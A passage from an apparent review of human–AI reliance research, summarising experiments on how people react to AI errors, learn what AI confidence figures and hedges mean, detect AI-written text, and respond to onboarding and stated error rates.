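A more recent experiment did not find the expected penalty for easy mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents whenever it succeeded. A computer drew a random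 price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. People do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a price they would have been glad to pay.

The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. As they predicted, people who saw more errors bid less, on average 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid slightly less than those who saw errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25), but the difference was not significant. The researchers had also expected this difference to grow when people saw several errors, but it did not.

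Their last hypothesis was that easy errors would reduce bids at least as much as the same number of hard errors plus two more, within a margin of five cents. This held for three easy errors against five hard ones, but narrowly failed for one easy error against three hard ones. The successful comparison doesn't show that easy errors count for more. Two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, so with a five-cent margin the hypothesis could hold even if difficulty made no difference.

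These results may not conflict with those of Dreyfuss and Raux. A drop of five percentage points in the expected chance of success would reduce the value of a 50-cent reward by only 2.5 cents, and the bids were not precise enough to rule out so small an effect. In the survey, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be also fell significantly more after easy errors than after hard ones. People who watched the tool fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones may also have noticed the pattern and bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. Those changes would partly cancel out in the average.

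The bids also suggest that participants reacted weakly to errors in general. Some saw the tool succeed nine times out of ten and others only five, a difference worth 20 cents per diagram, but their bids differed by six cents. Even someone who gave her earlier opinion of AI as much weight as the ten attempts should have bid about ten cents less after seeing five successes than after seeing nine. However, participants had to write the instructions themselves, and those who doubted their ability to do so would have had less reason to change their bids.

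People who rated an AI's ability to spot pedestrians near railway tracks also took difficulty into account, but they reacted mainly to the failure itself. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), missing someone who was barely visible lowered ratings by about 30 points, and missing someone who was easy to see lowered them by about 12 more. Successes affected ratings much less. Ratings were no higher when the AI had found all of fifteen people than when it had found the only person present.

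### From one task to the next

A chatbot's users must also decide what an error in one subject implies about another. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen an aid miss alarms went on trusting its diagnoses, but in the betting game, distrust spread. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong in only one of the two, bets fell by 0.9 cents in the affected subject and by 0.5 cents in the other. The results may differ because raising an alarm and diagnosing a fault are visibly different jobs, while trivia and mathematics are both questions that the same AI answers.

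Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI carried over in a similar way across their three tasks. When someone's belief in the AI was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was three to four points higher. This may be partly because some people are optimistic about AI whatever the task. But experience itself also seems to carry over. The order of the tasks was random, and the AI's real accuracy in one task predicted people's initial belief in the next when the researchers left participants' own estimates out of the analysis.

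Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants did not know that the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately, and an AI that fails at one task may well be a poor AI in general. Whether carry-over is rational seems to depend on how much people generalise.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) could answer this better in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* because they compared beliefs about an AI with beliefs about another person. They gave 203 people 16 sets of twelve trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right and how many an AI or another person had got right. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the true scores. The researchers chose AI models whose accuracy in each subject was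 close to that of the people they were compared with.

The researchers used item response theory to infer from the estimates what abilities participants believed the AI or the other person had. Examiners use the same method to work out students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from test scores. Participants recognised that an AI could be better at some subjects than others. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely related across subjects than a person's, although the real scores of the AIs and the people were about equally related. Seeing the true scores did not remove this expectation.

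The consequences were clearest with the less accurate AIs. After the first round, participants lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four subjects, even though they had been underestimating the AI at mathematics and video games. Estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, without reaching the AI's true scores. By the end, people still underestimated how much the AI's scores varied between subjects. Someone who learns this way will doubt an AI too much where it is strong and too little where it is weak, even if her overall opinion of it is about right.

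This tendency can also affect which tasks people hand over. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI. Humans were right on 78% of blue problems and 23% of green ones, while the AI was right on 66% of each, so the best policy was to give only the green problems to the AI. After each choice, participants learned whether their pick had succeeded.

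When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants found the best policy and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented it as a nameless "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% gave it every problem. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Most people in both groups learned where to use the AI just from seeing the results, though it helped that every problem had a colour and every choice got immediate feedback.

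### Do errors drive people away?

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises their finding that people became especially averse to a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they saw it outperform a human forecaster. According to Anthis and colleagues, people abandoned simple algorithms after even minor mistakes and punished them more harshly than they would a human adviser.

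If this were the general rule, experience of errors would mainly produce underreliance, and anyone training vigilance would need to be careful about showing people failures. One might expect this pattern in forecasting, because almost every forecast is off by some amount and an observer can see how much.

Later evidence is less uniform. Anthis and colleagues point to other research in which people preferred algorithms to human judgement, a pattern known as algorithm appreciation. They add that reliance depends on whether a task seems objective or subjective, and on whether people can override the algorithm's decision. In their own experiment, errors reduced bids, but people who had watched the tool fail half the time still offered an average of 21 cents for a chance to win 50 cents. Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs too little after errors. In Dreyfuss and Raux's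 study, a third of the participants who used the humanlike AI gave it even the problems that humans did better.

None of these results directly refutes the original claim, which concerns a choice between an algorithm and a human. Refuting it would require an experiment that shows people a human and an AI with similar records. Kelly and colleagues ran one, and their participants forgave the AI at least as readily as the human. After 16 sets of questions, participants still estimated the accurate AIs' scores at about 0.6 points out of twelve higher than those of people who had done equally well. But they only estimated scores, and someone might believe that an AI is more accurate and still prefer to follow a person or their own judgment. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people who felt more confident in their own ability were less likely to let the AI answer, even when they thought equally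 highly of it.

People can be reluctant to follow an AI for reasons other than having seen it fail. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people kept their own answer in most cases where the AI disagreed with them and was right. This may be partly because they had seen the AI make errors, but people who simply prefer their own judgement would do the same.

Aversion also requires people to notice the errors. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how well users estimate an aid's reliability as their exposure to it and the salience of its errors vary. Many chatbot errors are hard to notice. A user who never discovers that a citation was invented will count it as one more right answer, and by the formula above she should then trust the chatbot slightly more.

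## Can people learn which signs go with a wrong answer?

A user who finds out which answers were wrong can learn both how often the AI fails and which signs go with its failures. The wrong answers may have come with lower confidence figures, for example, or contradicted something the chatbot wrote earlier. If she learns to recognise such a sign, she can doubt the next wrong answer before being told it is wrong, without becoming more suspicious of correct ones. Participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game used a confidence figure in this way, but the figure was reliable apart from a few planted mistakes. Many real systems give confidence figures that are too high or too low, so users may first have to work out what the figures mean.

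### Fifty answers from a miscalibrated AI

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn which signs go with a wrong answer. In their experiment, 200 adults each watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, they saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful information.

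The AI was right half the time, but the meaning of its confidence differed between four randomly assigned groups.

| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, first 10 answers | Correct judgements, last 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
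| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

All four groups improved a lot. People in the standard group accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones at the start. By the end, they accepted 90% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones. By the formulas, d' rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, while response bias hardly changed (c went from about −0.3 to −0.2). So they became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones without becoming generally suspicious, which few of the warnings and courses clearly achieved.

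All four groups received feedback, but they serve as controls for one another. An answer given with 50% confidence was probably wrong in the overconfident group and probably right in the underconfident one. General practice with the task could not have taught people which was true in their group.

The reversed signal was the hardest to learn. People began below chance because they took high confidence as a good sign. Even in the last 20 answers, 44% of the group judged no more than 60% correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. By the end, the people who struggled gave the confidence figure almost no weight on average. They had mostly stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned to treat it as a bad one.

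### How one mistake changes expectations

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers used a model in which each person has two changing quantities. *Baseline trust*, b, is how much she trusts the AI regardless of its stated confidence. *Sensitivity*, w, is how much difference the stated confidence makes to her. When the AI states confidence c, she expects it to be right with probability v, where

log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c)

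The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 for 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts the AI's confidence without adjusting it.

She then learns whether the answer was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0). The gap between this outcome and her expectation, g − v, is her prediction error, and she adjusts both quantities in proportion to it:

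new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α × (g − v) × log-odds(c)

The learning rate, α, determines how large the adjustments are. Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule and first used it to describe conditioning.

Participants started with an average baseline of 0.60 and an average sensitivity of 0.69. Suppose someone with these values sees an answer that the AI gives with 90% confidence. The log-odds of v are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.2, or about 2.1, so she thinks the answer has about an 89% chance of being right. The answer is wrong, so her prediction error is −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18, her baseline falls to 0.44 and her sensitivity to 0.34. The next time the AI is 90% confident, she thinks its answer has a 76% chance of being right.

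The same mistake changes what she expects at other levels of confidence. At 50%, her expectation falls slightly, from 65% to 61%. At 10%, it rises from 29% to 43%, because she now thinks the confidence figure is less informative, whether it is high or low. Someone who had only become more suspicious would have lowered her expectations at every level.

The full model has separate learning rates for baseline trust and sensitivity, and for right and wrong answers. In the overconfident group, a wrong answer mainly lowered baseline trust (with a learning rate of 0.46) and barely affected sensitivity (0.05). This suits an overconfident AI, whose confidence figures are too high but still separate right answers from wrong ones. The fitted averages imply that this group began by accepting answers with more than about 25% confidence and ended by accepting those above about 66%, while the best threshold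 was about 75%. The underconfident group ended with a threshold of just under 30%, while the best was about 25%. The fitted thresholds depend on the accuracy of the model, which correctly predicted 75% of individual judgements.

The task was also much easier than judging a chatbot. People had only one cue to learn, and they received feedback after every answer. The AI made about 25 mistakes in 50 answers, while an AI that is right 95% of the time would have made two or three. The cue was also so informative that someone who used the best threshold in each group could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. In the standard group, for example, an answer given with 70% confidence was almost certainly right, and one given with 30% confidence was almost certainly wrong.

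### Telling people that the confidence is off

Telling people that an AI is overconfident would be quicker than letting them discover it over 50 answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried telling people in two experiments with 126 participants each, reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants identified the American city in a photograph, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Everyone did ten practice tasks, answered a survey and then did 30 more tasks without feedback.

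In the first experiment, people got no help during practice. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed its underconfidence, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. In the second experiment, the researchers told people beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on every practice task. The shares who noticed rose to 76% for the underconfident AI and 74% for the overconfident one.

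However, noticing the problem didn't significantly improve people's decisions. They went from adopting the overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time to 46%, but the advice improved their accuracy by 8.0 percentage points with the help and 7.2 without it. With a well-calibrated AI, the improvement was about 12 points in both experiments.

Besides losing trust in the confidence figures, people rated the AI's predictions as less trustworthy, although its accuracy was the same. This happened even with the underconfident AI, where the message gave an example of an AI that claimed 70% confidence and was right 90% of the time. People who were told that the AI was better than it claimed trusted its predictions less than people who were told nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that people may judge an AI socially, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

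The message about overconfidence may also have been too strong. It described an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the gap in the experiment was only 10 points. Participants who were told about the problem always received feedback too, so the experiments can't separate the two effects. They also can't show that telling people works worse than experience, because these participants had ten practice tasks, including three AI errors, while those in *Learning to Trust* had 50.

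### When people follow a misleading cue

People who have not learned what an AI's confidence means tend to take it at face value. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The label was accurate on eight of the 20, with high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. It was misleading on seven and medium on the other five.

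After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence label was helpful but by only two when it was misleading. They switched to wrong advice more readily when it came with high confidence, and they often ignored right advice that came with low confidence. People followed the labels even though they had little to gain from doing so, since eight were helpful and seven were misleading.

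The size of the difference is uncertain because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same labels. If the puzzles with misleading labels were harder, or if the AI's advice on them was wrong more often, people would have improved less on them regardless of the labels.

A reliable confidence figure may not be enough to improve people's decisions either. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, gave 72 people the income-prediction task that Ma and colleagues later used. The AI's confidence was well calibrated, and seeing it helped people trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that better decisions may also require people to know something the AI doesn't.

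Interfaces can also show how an AI reached its answer. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its technical details, or both.

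| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 62% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Plus explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Plus both | 77% | 65% | 67% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

People made more correct decisions with the fullest display, but mainly because they accepted more advice, both right and wrong. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong throughout, and they would have made even more correct decisions, 75%, by accepting all the advice.

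The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed. People who could see the agreement accepted more right advice (80% against 71%) and more wrong advice (75% against 62.5%). Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed, which made agreement worthless as a cue. Participants never learned whether a decision had been correct, so they could not have discovered this. The experiment shows that people treat agreement as a good sign by default, but not whether they could learn to use it when it does predict accuracy.

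### Cues in a chatbot's answer

Most chatbots don't display a confidence figure, but users can ask for one. Researchers often use a statistic called AUROC to measure how well such figures separate right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC was about 0.99 for the confidence figures in *Learning to Trust*, or about 0.01 when the signal was reversed.

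Language models do much worse. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested four of them, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The AUROC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across models and tasks. Their confidence therefore helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not by much for the worst combinations of model and task.

The same stated confidence can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about seven percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. It found that Claude models understated their confidence, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time.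 Someone who has learned to interpret one model's confidence may have to relearn this after switching to another.

Some models state nearly the same confidence for every answer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated between 90% and 100% confidence for almost all its answers. In one condition, 83% of the answers in that range were right, although their average stated confidence was 98.5%. A user could learn that "98%" means about 83%, but this would not tell her which answers to doubt. Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely, which at least gives users some variation to learn from.

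Users more often see confidence expressed in words, through hedges such as "I think" or "this might be". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found that five open-weight models, when not asked to hedge, hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. This gives an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Someone who rejected only the hedged answers would still have accepted about three quarters of the wrong ones.

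The models also failed to signal when they were guessing. The researchers removed an essential detail from each question, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and answered the rest of the time. The error rate among those answers rose from 39% to 52%, but the models did not hedge the wrong ones significantly more often. The best closed models may do better, but *MRI-Eval* (2026) found no relationship between hedging and errors in 5,460 answers by four models to questions about MRI scanners.

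Even where hedging predicts errors, it becomes a weaker reason to reject an answer as models improve. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and hedges right and wrong answers at the rates Sadi and colleagues found. Only about one hedged answer in ten would be wrong. This is still more than twice the rate for unhedged answers, so a hedge would be a reason to check an answer first, but rarely a reason to reject it.

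People seem to respond to hedges. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from real conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users were more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, and to dispute the answer, when the answer expressed uncertainty. But the researchers did not measure whether the answers were right, so users may have been questioning correct ones.

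Length does not seem to be a dependable sign of accuracy, even though longer answers look more thorough. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), a model with its reasoning mode on wrote its longest responses when researchers had given it misleading information, and its shortest when the information was helpful. That result concerns planted information, so it doesn't establish that long answers are usually worse. Length also affects whether people catch mistakes. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people shown a wrong AI answer were more likely to answer correctly themselves when the AI's answer was of medium length than when it was short or long.

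Fluency is probably even less useful, because it hardly varies between current models' answers. Explanations do vary in how convincing they seem, but in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people became worse at detecting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing. Reasoning that people found unhelpful was a useful warning in that experiment. They trusted the answers that came with it less, and most of those answers were wrong.

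Chatbots often cite authorities without saying where to find them. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the relevant answers cited research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. As with hedging, users were more likely to question answers that cited an authority.

Real sources seem to help people more than explanations do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones. A source differs from the other cues because the user can open it and compare it with the answer. The user may learn little just from seeing that an answer cites a source, as the lawyers' made-up cases show.

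Citations may also reassure doctors who have not examined them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) raises this possibility, but all the AI advice in the study included citations, so it cannot show how much they contributed. The paper proposes pairing right and wrong advice with citations that support it, contradict it or merely concern the same topic. This would show whether doctors respond to what a source contains or only to its presence.

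**Inconsistency.** Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question seems the most promising of these cues. *Confidence Comes from Experience* also measured how well agreement across ten answers predicted accuracy, and found AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.79 to 0.85 for stated confidence on the same tasks. Agreement was slightly better than stated confidence for Gemini 2.5 Flash and clearly worse for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

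According to *PaperTrail*, Kim and colleagues identified inconsistency as a separate sign that people take to mean a model is unreliable. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) describes research in which people were more sensitive to whether a model's responses were consistent than to whether they were correct. This should help people doubt a model that contradicts itself, but mislead them when it makes the same mistake every time.

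A chatbot user normally sees only one answer, so she would have to ask again to learn whether the model is consistent. Asking in a new conversation is probably better, because the model may otherwise repeat its earlier answer or change it to suit the doubt she has expressed. Few people would ask ten times, and comparing two or three answers would presumably be less informative.

### Recognising AI-written text

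Some people become extremely good at a different task, judging whether an AI wrote a text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to label articles as human or AI-written. On the first 60 articles, five people who often used language models for writing recognised 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled 4% of the human ones. The other four recognised 57% of the AI articles and mislabelled 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Across 300 articles, the majority vote of the five heavy users was wrong once.

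The heavy users had learned real cues, such as words that the models of 2024 overused ("crucial" and "vibrant", for instance), formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. The others looked for the wrong things. For example, they took any unusual word as a sign of AI and expected machines to make more grammatical mistakes than people. But one heavy user recognised only 17% of articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro, and none when the researchers had the model disguise its style.

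Most people cannot reliably tell AI text from human text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists many studies in which people could not do so or did only slightly better than chance. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) also found no reliable ability among 1,054 people, but about 98% of their texts were machine-written, so the comparison rests on very few human-written texts.

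None of this measures whether people can tell true answers from false ones. Loth and colleagues asked people to rate a news text's origin and its truth separately, because a machine can accurately paraphrase a true story and a person can invent a false one. The word "crucial" can reveal that a machine wrote a text, but a chatbot's user already knows that, and the word may appear just as often in the chatbot's right answers as in its wrong ones.

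Research on AI-written text offers further evidence that feedback can correct mistaken ideas about cues. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those told after each pair whether they had been right chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest. Only those given feedback improved as they went on. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most certain, apparently because they held firm but false beliefs about how AI writes. How often people used AI did not predict their accuracy. It did in the study by Russell and colleagues, but that study selected people who used AI specifically for writing and gave them whole articles to read.

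## Can people be taught where a particular AI goes wrong?

Most cues in a chatbot's answer are weak guides to whether it is right, but the question may be a better one. A user who knows that an AI often fails at statistics and rarely at history can doubt its answer to a statistics question before reading it. *Onboarding* is training before use that teaches people where a particular AI does well and badly.

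### Nine lessons about a simulated AI

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) based their onboarding on the assumption that people facing a new question recall similar ones and do what worked for those. If nothing similar comes to mind, they fall back on their earlier opinion of the AI. If so, a few well-chosen examples could guide people through many cases. The algorithm starts from questions where the researchers know whether the AI or a person is more likely to be right. It picks the example, and the group of similar questions around it, that would most reduce the human-AI team's errors if the person learned the lesson. It then repeats the search for the next example.

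Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages, either by writing their own answer or by pressing a button to let the AI answer. They trained on nine examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then two more questions that marked the edge of the example's group of questions, and ten words typical of that group. Finally, they wrote down a rule about when to use the AI, which they could reread during the test of 15 further questions.

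The researchers had first examined a real question-answering model, but found only a few small groups of questions where it tended to fail, so they simulated an AI instead. The simulated AI was always right on some of eleven topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on the others. Few real error patterns would be so easy to describe.

The training did not raise scores overall. The 50 trained participants scored 58.2% and the 50 untrained participants scored 57.6%, based on how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The trained group was at a disadvantage, because only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. When trained participants answered for themselves, they scored 68%, against 58% for the untrained, so they may have learned which questions to answer themselves. But the averages imply that trained participants let the AI answer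 60% of the questions it would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong, a d' of only 0.2. In the untrained group, the figures were 61% and 39%.

Half of the trained participants wrote accurate rules. Of the rest, 14 wrote rules that were too broad (for example, that the AI was good at "people", when it was good at musicians), too narrow, or about something other than the topic, and 11 wrote irrelevant ones. Those with accurate rules scored 62.8% and the others 53.5%, but more careful people may have done better at both the rules and the test. Even the people with accurate rules often didn't follow them. When they let the AI answer, it was right 53% of the time. Choosing at random when to let it answer would have given 47%, and following the rules consistently nearly 100%.

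### Letting a computer write the rules

Because so many people had failed to work out the rules, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had a language model write them. Their method has five steps:

1. The researchers record how well people do alone, and when they choose to rely on the AI.
2. A program places every case on a numerical map, called an embedding, where similar cases lie close together.
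3. An algorithm searches the map for regions where people tend to make the wrong choice between using the AI and ignoring it.
4. A language model compares cases inside and outside each region and describes the difference. The program looks for cases that don't fit the description, and the model revises it. In one example, a description of highways at night came to include the absence of traffic.
5. The user tries a case from each region with the AI's help and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the rule, further examples, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. Afterwards, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

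In one experiment, participants decided whether blurred road pictures contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In another, participants answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from anatomy to marketing, and GPT-3.5 gave them answers with short explanations. Whenever a test case fell into one of the regions, some participants also saw on-screen advice on whether to use the AI. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

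| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI and onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, onboarding and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI and on-screen advice only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI and simpler onboarding | 80.4% | not tested |

With the traffic lights, only the full onboarding led to significantly better results than the AI's help alone (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons). People who received it also pressed the button to use the AI's answer more often, on 26% of pictures instead of 17%. Using the AI's answer more often could not by itself have raised their accuracy above the AI's own 79%, so they probably also got better at choosing when to use it, or at spotting traffic lights.

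Mozannar and colleagues argue that the gain came from more than familiarity with the task, because a simpler onboarding produced no significant gain. The simpler version offered practice and feedback but no written rules, and a different algorithm chose its regions. However, the two versions differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, so practice with feedback may account for much of the improvement.

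Onboarding made no difference with the multiple-choice questions. On-screen advice without onboarding added about six seconds per question and seemed to lower accuracy by five points, although this drop was not significant after correction. The researchers suggest that participants had little to gain from overruling GPT-3.5 because it was so much better than they were. Its explanations also sometimes included expressions of uncertainty, which may already have alerted people to some errors.

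Every participant in both experiments, trained or not, had read a card giving the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on some types of cases. The comparisons therefore show the effect of the lessons beyond that of reading the card.

### Predicting a language model's failures

Someone who has learned that GPT-3.5 is bad at a subject may still get a question wrong because she doesn't know the answer either. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argued that a test of onboarding should measure whether people can predict the AI's failures. They repeated the multiple-choice experiment with the same automatically written rules. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged the same 20 questions before and after the training, recording for each whether they would use the AI, would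 not, or were uncertain.

Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). But the study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

Another concern is that most or all of the gain may reflect learning how the test worked. Five of the questions matched none of the rules, and accuracy on these rose from 0% to 63%. The correct response seems to have been to recognise that no rule applied, which nobody could do before learning the rules. Those five questions alone would raise the average score by about 16 points, compared with a total gain of 20 points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points for the others.

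The effect of training varied by subject. Accuracy at predicting GPT-3.5's performance rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, which the rules covered, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, which they did not. The rules listed sociology as one of the AI's strengths, and people seem to have taken moral scenarios for sociology. They predicted failure for 16 of the moral scenarios questions before training and for only three afterwards, so the training had made them trust the AI on a subject where it was weak.

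Poor rules may also have held people back. Stringham and colleagues tested whether programs could rediscover known error patterns, and had another model rate the match from 1 to 5. The 2023 algorithm never averaged more than 3.25 on any set of errors. Showing GPT-4o all the mistakes and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, with averages of up to 4.47.

### Telling people the error rate

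A much simpler way to teach people about a particular AI is to tell them how often it is right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested this with 377 Americans, who looked at photographs of 160 faces. For each face, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their estimate. Half of the participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy. The rest read that it was right about 76% of the time, and they also saw with every verdict that it correctly classified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

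The information improved people's beliefs about the AI somewhat. Afterwards, informed participants misjudged its overall accuracy by 14 percentage points on average, and uninformed participants by 18. But the average estimate was almost the same in both groups (68% and 67%), so even people who had read the true figure tended to underestimate it.

The more detailed figures were also easy to misread. They give the chance of each verdict when the person's age is known, while a user needs the chance that a verdict is right. Among 100 people over 21 and 100 under 21, the AI answers "over" correctly 83 times and wrongly 30 times, so that verdict is right 73% of the time. It answers "under" correctly 70 times and wrongly 17 times, so that verdict is right 80% of the time. "Under" was therefore the more reliable verdict, even though its figure of 70% is lower than the 83% for "over". Informed participants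 believed that "over" was right 71% of the time and "under" only 62%. Uninformed participants made the same mistake, so the figures failed to correct it but didn't cause it.

People's use of the advice hardly changed. Their final estimates fell on the correct side of 50% about 66% of the time, while the AI was right 76% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly. Across both groups, people who had put the chance of "over 21" between 40% and 50% raised it by only eight points when the AI said "over". By Bayes' rule, someone who started at 45% should have gone up to about 69%, assuming that the person's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. These people needed to accept more of the advice, but an accurate figure did not persuade them to.

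A stated error rate seemed to help in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, but their participants could check the tissue sample for themselves. People who look again at a face may still be unsure of the person's age.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, gave people more specific information about the kind of error to expect. Seventy people recruited at a Canadian university searched sonar images for naval mines with an aid that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers used two settings that changed how readily the aid raised an alarm, but it was right on 83% of images at both settings. At one setting, it raised a false alarm on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it raised a false alarm on 24% of the images without a mine and missed 10% of the mines. The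 researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use and what false-alarm rate to expect.

The information did not significantly improve people's ability to tell images with mines from images without them, but it did make their response bias more stable. When the aid raised more alarms, uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine, even though mines were no more common, while informed participants hardly changed. Informed participants also trusted the aid more on both settings, so knowing about a weakness doesn't necessarily lower trust.

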